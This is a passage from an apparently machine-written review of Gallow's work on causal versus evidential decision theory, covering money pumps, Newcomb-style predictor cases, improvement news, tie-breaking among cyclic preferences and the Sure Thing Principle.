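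You might instead deny that each later choice should be judged separately from the earlier ones. Gallow cites Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman for the view that your earlier choices, and your reasons for them, constrain what you may rationally do later. If rationality requires you to carry out a plan you made at the start to keep your money, decline A and take B, you lose nothing. Gallow doesn't say whether this view is correct, because it doesn't favour either side. Causalists and evidentialists can both say that you should form the best plan and keep to it, and then neither has to worry about these sequences. Either side has to explain its losses if it rejects the view.

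Gustafsson thinks this kind of resoluteness is irrational. By the third stage of the plan, your $60 is safe and C looks better than B by 70, so you would have to choose against your preference to follow a plan that has already served its purpose. If making the plan changes your preferences so that you prefer B to C at that stage, then you have avoided the loss by giving up the cycle, as defenders of the money-pump argument recommend.

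### Sequences in which evidentialists lose

Wells thinks a sequential example refutes EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has guessed which you will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she expected you to take the box for free, and off if it holds the invoice and she expected you to buy. Otherwise she tossed a coin to set the light. You may look at the light first, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

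Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, buying the box is a sure sign of the cheque and is worth $3,000 to an evidentialist, while taking it for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667, while taking the box for free is a sure sign of the invoice and is worth −$4,000. So evidentialists who look will buy the box either way. Before looking, they value buying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000, so they pay the $2,000 to stop themselves from looking and lose $1,000 on average. Causalists look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average. Since a fair coin determined what was in the box, neither group had better opportunities.

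Wells considers the excuse that evidentialists lose only because they can't bind themselves. He answers that causalists can't bind themselves either, so this can't explain why evidentialists do worse. The same answer works against Gallow's defence of causalists in Pay or A, where evidentialists break even although they can't bind themselves either. Wells allows a weaker excuse for results that no theory could avoid without binding, but it doesn't cover the loss in Pay or A, which EDT avoids. Gallow accepts the parallel and concludes that a causalist who endorses Wells's argument must give up Minimal CDT, but he would rather give up the argument.

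In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Arif Ahmed defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse. He finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson explains Ahmed's complaint this way: the two agents begin with different evidence, because each knows which theory they will follow later. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists expect a full box and causalists an empty one. Ahmed's complaint would also help causalists in Pay or A, where they pay only because of what they expect to do later, but not with the assistant's final offer, since no further choice follows it. Ahmed also gives a case in which causalists do worse with the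 same opportunities.

Weatherson gives an example that avoids the complaint. You see a coin land and say "Up" or "Down", and then Demon, who has predicted your strategy but can't see the coin, guesses how it landed. If it lands heads, you get 40 for Up if Demon guesses heads and 400 if he guesses tails, and nothing for Down, so everyone says Up. If it lands tails, your expected payoffs are:

| | Demon expected Up after tails | Demon expected Down after tails |
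|---|---|---|
| You say Up | 34 | 40 |
| You say Down | 22 | 44 |

Evidentialists compare 34 with 44 and say Down. This reveals how the coin landed, and they average 42. The theory Gallow proposed in 2020 favours Up, which is 12 better than Down in the first column and only 4 worse in the second. Its followers say Up however the coin lands, so Demon has to guess at random, and they average 127.

Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average winnings to decide between theories, not that Gallow's theory is better. Most of the difference in average winnings comes from the prize of 400, which you can win only if the coin lands heads, when the two theories give the same advice. If the prize were below 60, evidentialists would do better on average, though neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson's conclusion would help causalists explain away their average loss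 of $60, but not the causal dominance, which doesn't depend on averages.

### Whether the defence excuses too much

Gustafsson opens with a professor who prefers contract C to A for the salary, B to C for the prestige, and A to B for the prestige again. A dean charges $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges the professor has contract A again and $60 less. Someone who foresaw this could refuse some of the trades, so Gustafsson constructs a version that works on people with foresight. The professor can pay a little for A now. After declining that, the professor can take B, and after declining B, must choose between C and A. The professor would choose C at the end, and would therefore take B before that, so the professor pays for A at the start. The reasoning is the same as in Pay or A. The professor can't bind later selves any more than the causalist can, so if that inability excuses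 the causalist, it also excuses the professor.

Gallow concedes part of this. Diachronic Dutch book arguments try to show that someone is irrational because they would accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Gallow says that people who like these arguments will have to formulate them much more carefully, but he doesn't say how. One possibility is to use them only when a person's choices are no evidence about the state. They would still apply to the professor, since accepting one contract is no evidence about what is in the others. They wouldn't count against causalists, who have no cyclic preferences in such cases.

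But this restriction makes the inability to bind yourself largely irrelevant, since both the professor and the causalist have it. Only the causalist has a reason for the cycle, which is that in each pair one box has the higher utility whichever you take. An evidentialist will not think this is a good reason, and will see the lost $60 as further evidence against it.

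## Gallow's stable theory and what it costs

No New Cycles stops the revised principles from conflicting with Minimal CDT in Utility Cycle, but they might still conflict in some other decision. To rule this out, Gallow needs only one theory that implies Minimal CDT and always satisfies both principles. He uses the theory he proposed in 2020 in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, and says it doesn't have to be plausible for this purpose. Its plausibility matters more to causalists who want to give up orthodox CDT, since they need a replacement.

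### Improvement news

Evidentialists take box L in Newcomb's problem because choosing it is good news about what is in the boxes. Orthodox causalists ignore whatever a choice would tell them. Gallow thinks you should ignore news about how good things already are, but not news about how much better your option makes things than an alternative would. He calls the latter improvement news. When you compare X with Y, the improvement news that X carries is

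U_X(X) − U_X(Y)

and the improvement news that Y carries is U_Y(Y) − U_Y(X). You have reason to prefer the option with the higher number, and the difference between the two numbers is the strength of that reason.

In Newcomb's problem, the number for M is 20 − 10 = 10 and the number for L is 90 − 100 = −10, so you should take M. The rule does not use the comparison of 90 with 20, which persuades evidentialists. The rule also implies Minimal CDT, because if X has the higher utility whichever option you choose, the number for X is positive and the number for Y is negative.

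In Death in Damascus, the number for Aleppo is 4 − 6 = −2 and the number for Damascus is 1 − 9 = −8. Whichever city you choose, you will expect the other to have been better, but by much less if you choose Aleppo. On Gallow's theory, you should therefore go to Aleppo, however likely you think you are to go there. Deliberational causalists instead end up 80% confident that they will go to Aleppo and indifferent between the two cities.

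Evidentialists also go to Aleppo, since 4 is more than 1. They disagree with Gallow's rule in a case from Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory*, which uses the same rule for choices between two options. If a reliable predictor expected you to take box A, she put $10,000 in it. If she expected you to take B, she put $1,000 in B and had already paid a million dollars into your bank account. Evidentialists take B because doing so is evidence that you already have the million. Under Gallow's rule, you take A because it is $10,000 better than B if you choose A, while B is only $1,000 better than A if you choose B.

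This decision is self-reinforcing, and some people think that either choice is rational in such cases. Podgorski notes that one could change the rule to permit either choice. *An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025), which doesn't discuss Gallow, proposes a similar rule that permits an option if and only if the option is ratifiable. In Pruss's example, you must choose between two strange flavours of ice cream, A and B. People with a certain gene tend to choose A and enjoy only A, while people without it tend to choose B and enjoy only B. You have a 75% chance of having the gene, so orthodox CDT recommends A. But you would be glad of either choice once you had made it, so Pruss concludes that both are permissible.

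Gallow's rule is more demanding. Suppose that 90% of people with the gene choose A and 90% of people without it choose B. If you choose A, there is a 96% chance that you have the flavour you like, but if you choose B, the chance is 75%. Gallow's rule therefore requires A. Pruss's rule also has trouble with self-undermining decisions, because it permits neither city in Death in Damascus. Pruss admits that it is weird for no option to be permissible.

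### Ranking three or more options

With more than two options, these comparisons can form a cycle. In Gallow's example, Improvement Cycle, you choose one of three boxes, P, Q and R. If the predictor expected P, she put $50 in R. If she expected Q, she put $150 in P, and if she expected R, she put $100 in Q. The other boxes are empty, and her predictions are as reliable as in Utility Cycle. The utilities are:

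| | If you take P | If you take Q | If you take R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Utility of Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Utility of R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Comparing P with Q gives 15 − 10 = 5 for P and 10 − 120 = −110 for Q, so you have a reason of strength 115 to prefer P to Q. Likewise, you have a reason of strength 80 to prefer Q to R, and one of strength 15 to prefer R to P.

You can't act on all three reasons without having cyclic preferences, so Gallow gives priority to the stronger ones. He goes through the preferences from strongest to weakest, striking out any that would complete a cycle with those already kept. Here he keeps P over Q and Q over R and strikes out R over P, so you should take P. Nicolaus Tideman proposed the same procedure for elections in 1987, with candidates in place of options and the size of a majority in place of the strength of a reason.

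If one option beats every other in pairwise comparisons, this procedure always ranks it first, because none of its wins can be part of a cycle. An option that loses to every other always comes last. So the theory rules out box E, the bill for $1,000, even though IIA′ doesn't rule it out when the other three boxes are available.

In Utility Cycle, you have reasons to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, each with strength 140. Because they are tied, you can list these preferences in any order. If A over C comes last, you strike it out and C ranks highest. If one of the other preferences comes last, A or B ranks highest instead. Gallow doesn't want an arbitrary choice of order to determine which options are permissible, so he counts an option as permissible if it ranks highest under at least one acceptable way of breaking ties. All three boxes are therefore permissible.

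### Satisfying the revised principles

Suppose that X is impermissible in a smaller decision, which is a subdecision of a larger one in the sense of No New Cycles. The values and conditional probabilities match, so every comparison between the old options has the same strength as before. No old option is in a cycle with a new one, so a preference between two old options can complete a cycle only with other preferences between old options. You therefore strike out the same preferences between them as before. Whatever ranked above X in the smaller decision still ranks above it, so X is still impermissible, as IIA′ requires. Gallow says that the theory satisfies NEE′ for similar reasons, and that Podgorski's theories satisfy both principles too.

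Orthodox CDT doesn't always satisfy IIA′. In Fortunate Prediction, you choose between boxes F, F\* and G. If the predictor expected F or F\*, she put $50 in each of them and nothing in G. If she expected G, she put $60 in G and nothing in the others. She is 80% reliable. Suppose you give equal probabilities to all the options on the menu:

| | F, F\* and G | F and G only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she expected F or F\* | 0.6 | 0.5 |
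| Utility of F | 30 | 25 |
| Utility of G | 24 | 30 |

Orthodox CDT permits F on the full menu but forbids it once you remove its duplicate, F\*. The preferences aren't cyclic, because G beats both F and F\* in pairwise choices and you are indifferent between F and F\*. The smaller choice is therefore a subdecision of the larger one, so orthodox CDT violates IIA′. Deliberation doesn't remove the violation, because F's lead on the full menu grows as you become more confident of taking F, and G's lead on the smaller menu grows as you become more confident of taking G. On Gallow's theory, G beats F by 38 to 28 on both menus.

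Orthodox causalists can reply, as with Utility Cycle, that these are different decisions because the state probabilities differ. They can also deny that you should give each box the same probability. If adding F\* only split the probability you had given to F, the predictor would be as likely as before to have predicted G, and G would still have the higher expected utility. But orthodox CDT has no rule for dividing your probabilities, so the number of identical boxes can affect which option it recommends. Gallow proves that adding a duplicate never changes which of the other options his theory permits.

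Orthodox CDT faces a related problem even without duplicate options. In the Frustrator, Gallow again gives you three boxes and a predictor who is 80% reliable. Box C always holds $40. If she expected you to choose A, she put $100 in B, and if she expected B, she put $100 in A. If she expected C, she put $40 in both A and B. Suppose you think you are equally likely to choose each available box. When only A and C are available, orthodox CDT values C at $40 and A at $28, so it prefers C. It prefers C to B by the same margin when only those two are available. But when all three are available, it values A and B at about $47 each and ranks C last. Gallow's theory ranks C first in all three cases.

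### Rejecting the only ratifiable option

Schwarz recalls in the blog post *Back to ratificationism?* that in the early 1980s, a popular response to unstable decisions was to add the requirement that your choice be ratifiable. Gallow's theory sometimes ranks the only ratifiable option last. In Three Shells, which Gallow takes from Skyrms, there is always $1 under shell F. A perfect predictor has filled the other two:

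| | She expected F | She expected G | She expected H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shell G | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Shell H | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Only F is ratifiable, because if you take G or H, you will wish you had taken the other. But G is $8 better than F if you take G, whereas F is only $1 better than G if you take F, and the same is true of H. So Gallow's theory permits G and H and ranks F last.

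Gallow thinks this is the intuitive verdict, and it is hard to disagree. Pruss's rule requires you to take the $1. On Skyrms's and Joyce's views, someone who starts out 95% sure of taking F will find that F has the highest utility and become even more sure of taking it. Even the change Podgorski mentions, which permits both options in a self-reinforcing choice between two, would let you take F, because F would then tie with G and H. So at least those who share Gallow's intuition about the shells have a reason to leave his two-option rule as it is.

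### Choosing a dominated option

In the Semi-Frustrator, a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, you point to a white box or a black box and get what is inside it. A predictor has put $100 in the box she didn't expect you to point to and left the other empty. If you point with your left hand, she is certain to have predicted your choice. If you point with your right hand, there is only a 50% chance that she did, but you pay a small fee, say $1.

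Whatever she predicted, you do $1 better by pointing to the same box with your left hand. So each right-handed option is causally dominated. But if you use your left hand, you will certainly get the empty box. Gallow's theory gives you these reasons:

- strength 98 to prefer the right hand on black to the left hand on white, and the right hand on white to the left hand on black;
- strength 2 to prefer the left hand to the right on each box.

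Together these form a cycle. You keep the two strong preferences and one of the weak ones. Either the right hand on white or the right hand on black then ranks highest, depending on which weak preference you keep. Both are therefore permissible, and the left-handed options aren't. So here the theory *requires* you to choose a dominated option.

Many causalists will find this hard to accept, because dominance is the usual argument for taking M in Newcomb's problem. Gallow replies that domination always gives you a reason against an option, but that stronger reasons can override it when they form a cycle, which never happens in a choice between just two options. He compares the Semi-Frustrator to a case in which God asks you to name a number and gives you that many days in heaven. Every number is dominated by a larger one, but surely you may still name one. Gallow's view is that when there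 is a reason against every option, having a reason against it doesn't by itself rule an option out.

The comparison is limited because every option in heaven is dominated, whereas nothing dominates the left-handed options. One could also use Gallow's story about Oliver to object to his theory. If Oliver had looked into the boxes, he would want you to use your left hand, whatever he saw. Gallow can answer that Oliver would also want you to point to a particular box. Knowing only that he wants you to use your left hand doesn't tell you which box would benefit him.

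### Barnett's cyclic preferences and Podgorski's tournament

David Barnett accepts Gallow's rule for two options and applies it to every pair on a larger menu. This implies that in Improvement Cycle, you should prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, all at once. Gallow thinks that such preferences are irrational and perhaps impossible, since swapping R for Q and then Q for P is a way of swapping R for P. His own theory avoids cycles within any single menu but not across menus, so someone who follows it still pays the $60 in Pay or A.

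*Tournament Decision Theory* compares each option with every other, using Gallow's two-option rule to decide which wins. Podgorski suggests several ways to choose the overall winners. The one he uses as an illustration picks the smallest group of options that beat everything outside the group, regardless of how large the victories are. It therefore permits all three boxes in Improvement Cycle, even R, although if you take R you will expect Q to be better by 75.

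Hare and Hedden's example Three Crates also separates the two theories. A perfectly reliable demon has filled three boxes:

| | He expected A | He expected B | He expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Box B | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| Box C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hare and Hedden argue that causalists must take C, the only ratifiable option, even though it will be empty. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 1,000. Podgorski treats this as a three-way tie. Gallow's theory always keeps the preference for A over C, so it permits A and B but not C. This is an improvement, but you will also get nothing if you take B.

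Podgorski's approach is safer about dominance, because a dominated option is never permissible unless the option that dominates it is too. In the Semi-Frustrator, the approach makes all four options permissible, including the left-handed ones that are certain to get you an empty box. Adding an impermissible option also never changes which of the others are permissible.

Podgorski proves that some dependence on third options is unavoidable. Suppose a theory gives each option an overall value and satisfies Podgorski's version of IIA, so that how X ranks against Y depends only on the four utilities involving just those two. If all four utilities are the same for two options, A and C, then A and C must be tied, so they must compare in the same way with a third option, B. But A and C can have quite different utilities if you choose B, and B's utility if you choose A can be quite different from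 its utility if you choose C. So these utilities can't affect the ranking, which can depend only on U_X(X) and U_Y(Y), as it does for evidentialists.

### Giving up the Sure Thing Principle

Suppose you are considering a bet that the world will end tonight. If it ends, no money will change hands, so it seems you can ignore that possibility and ask whether the bet is good if the world survives. Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle generalises this idea. The causal version that Gallow uses applies when your choice has no influence on whether a proposition E is true, and options A and B are equally rational supposing that E is false. In that case, A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B supposing that E is true.

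A variation on Death in Damascus shows why Gallow's theory violates this. Suppose that Death may have taken the day off, in which case you will live wherever you go. If you go to Damascus, there is an 80% chance that he has, and if you go to Aleppo, there is no chance of it. Otherwise everything is as before. Supposing that you go to Damascus, the utilities are now

Damascus: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

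Aleppo: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8

So the improvement news is −1.6 for Damascus and still −2 for Aleppo, and on Gallow's theory you should now go to Damascus. But the cities are equally good if Death has the day off, and the theory favours Aleppo if he doesn't. By the Sure Thing Principle, you should go to Aleppo.

This is awkward for Gallow, because Death's day off looks like the sort of good news he tells us to ignore. He could reply that it is also news about how much your choice matters. If you go to Damascus, you probably haven't made a mistake, because you would probably have lived in either city. Barnett and Podgorski face the same problem, because they use the same rule for choices between two options.

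Gallow proves that the problem is much more general. He counts a theory as stable here only if it also ranks all the options without cycles. No such theory can satisfy the Sure Thing Principle along with two weak conditions:

- An option is irrational if, like box E, even its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative.
- If you are neutral about risk, replacing uncertain payoffs with their expected values makes no difference, so the verdict depends only on the utilities U_Y(X).

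The proof generalises the trick with Death's day off. By adding a state in which all the options are equally good, you can shrink the differences in value between them on the supposition that you choose A, without changing anything on the supposition that you choose B. A theory that satisfies the Sure Thing Principle must therefore give the same verdict however much you shrink or stretch the differences on one supposition.

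Suppose each of two options, A and B, is worth 0 if you choose it and 1 if you choose the other. A stable theory must call this symmetric decision a tie. Now add a state with a small probability δ, the same whichever option you choose, in which A pays 1 and B pays 0. A is better in that state and tied with B otherwise, so by the Sure Thing Principle A is better overall. But if you choose A, A is now worth δ and B is worth 1 − δ, while if you choose B, they are still worth 1 and 0. Stretching the first pair of values turns it back into 0 and 1. This gives the original decision, which was a tie, contradicting the verdict that A is better.

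A weaker version of the principle applies only when A and B would lead to the same outcome if E is false. Gallow shows that no stable theory can satisfy even this version if we strengthen the first condition to require that removing such a bad option never makes a rational choice irrational.

Evidentialists face the same choice between principles, since their theory is stable and meets these conditions. Arntzenius faces it too. Gallow notes that Skyrms's and Joyce's theories also violate the Sure Thing Principle, even though they are unstable. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle but violates the strengthened condition. In Gallow's example, door P always wins you $100 and door X always loses you $100. Door Q wins you $101 if a perfect predictor expected you to choose X, and nothing otherwise. If you are nearly sure that you will choose X, orthodox CDT requires Q. If X is no longer an option,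 it requires P.
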